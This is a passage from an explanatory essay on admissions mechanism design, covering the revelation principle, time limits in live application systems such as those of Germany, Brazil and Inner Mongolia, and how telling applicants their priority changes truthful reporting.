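Mediated mechanisms restore the revelation principle for equilibria based on a common prior, but participants still rely on that prior. They also restore it for strategies that are best under every belief, which is the version that makes beliefs irrelevant. For strategies that are only a best response to each list of reports, Phade and Anantharam prove the principle when everyone sees the same message and leave open whether it holds with private messages. None of these results shows that a mechanism can achieve a particular goal.

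If types are independent, the organiser can also present each participant's possible messages as a menu of lotteries with stated odds. If the participant trusts the odds, she can pick the lottery she likes best without any beliefs about the other participants. The organiser still needs the prior to calculate the odds.

The framework covers a single round of reports and finite sets of types and outcomes. It leaves out sequential decisions and actions that participants take on their own, such as how hard an employee works after signing a contract. It also has no reference point that moves with expectations, so it does not solve Kim's problem.

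### Running out of time

Live procedures take time. If 100,000 applicants, about as many as Hungary places each year, chose one after another for a minute each, the process would take more than two months. It can be faster if schools make many offers at once, but applicants still need time to respond in every round.

Chen, Pereyra and Zhu (2025), in *Time-constrained Dynamic Mechanisms for College Admissions*, compare the time limits in four existing systems.

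| System | Time allowed | What applicants learn during the process |
|---|---|---|
| German universities | 31 days | Their rank at each university they applied to |
| Schools in Wake County, US | 2 weeks | How many applicants have put each school first |
| Brazilian universities | 5 days | The current cutoff score at each university |
| Universities in Inner Mongolia, China | 11 hours | Current cutoffs, and their rank at the university they have chosen |

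The German system comes closest to the version that Dreyfuss and colleagues recommend, because applicants receive offers during the process and can hold several. Grenet, He and Kübler studied it in 2022 and, according to Chen and colleagues, found that combining a sequential stage with ranked lists helps students discover what they want. This benefit is separate from avoiding disappointment. In Brazil and Inner Mongolia, students instead apply to a university and revise their choice as they learn more.

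A deadline that stops the process early can undo its benefits. Suppose Pia, Raj and Sam have scores of 90, 80 and 70, and North, South and Hill have one seat each. In the first round, Pia and Raj apply to North, Sam applies to South, and North rejects Raj. In the second, Raj would apply to South and displace Sam, who would apply to Hill in the third. If the process stops after the first round, Raj has no place, although he has priority over Sam at South. If it stops after the second, Sam has no place, although Hill has an empty seat.

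Chen and colleagues prove that this pattern always holds if students apply to the best university that would currently take them. Whenever a deadline gets one student a better place than deferred acceptance would, a student with a higher score misses out on a place he would otherwise have had. If preferences are random, an early stop never lowers a student's chance of her first choice or of no place, and never raises her chance of any place in between. Someone who fears disappointment would probably dislike this trade. A deadline also gives students with ordinary preferences a reason to guess what others will do. If Raj had foreseen the early stop, he would have applied to South at the start.

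Inner Mongolia's system has some of these problems. A newspaper described a student applying for one of ten seats at Beijing Normal University. Her rank moved between tenth and eleventh as the deadline approached, but she kept her choice and got in. In Chen and colleagues' data, more than 10% of students ended up without a place. More than 5% of students had no place even though their score was above the final cutoff at a university they had applied to earlier that day. The researchers can't observe what these students wanted, but most would presumably have preferred that university to no place.

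Bó and Hakimov have proposed ending such a process with a round of ranked lists and deferred acceptance. Chen and colleagues worry that this would make the system less transparent, and transparency was the main reason officials gave for adopting live applications. The final round would also let loss-averse students rule out schools in advance again, though by then fewer of them would be unsure of their result.

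### Telling applicants where they stand

An organiser who can't run a live process might instead tell applicants their priority before they submit their lists. Meisner and von Wangenheim expect that helping students judge their standing will usually make them more truthful, but their conditions for truthful reporting imply that it can also make them less truthful.

Suppose every applicant has a Λ of 1.5 and a guaranteed local place, so each ranks the elite school first only if they think their chance of getting in is at least 1/3. Half of them are strong and half are weak, but nobody knows which group they belong to. If strong applicants have a 0.7 chance at the elite school and weak ones 0.1, everyone estimates their chance at 0.4 and reports truthfully. Telling applicants their priority then makes the weak ones rank the local school first. If the chances are instead 0.5 and 0.06, everyone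 estimates 0.28 and ranks the local school first, and telling them their priority makes the strong ones truthful. The Berlin experiment found a similar split, although its evidence was weak for the strongest students.

The organiser could remove the problem by telling each applicant exactly which schools she could attain. But those schools depend on the other applicants' lists as well as on her priority, so the organiser can identify them only after the others have committed to their lists. The organiser would therefore still have to take applicants in sequence.
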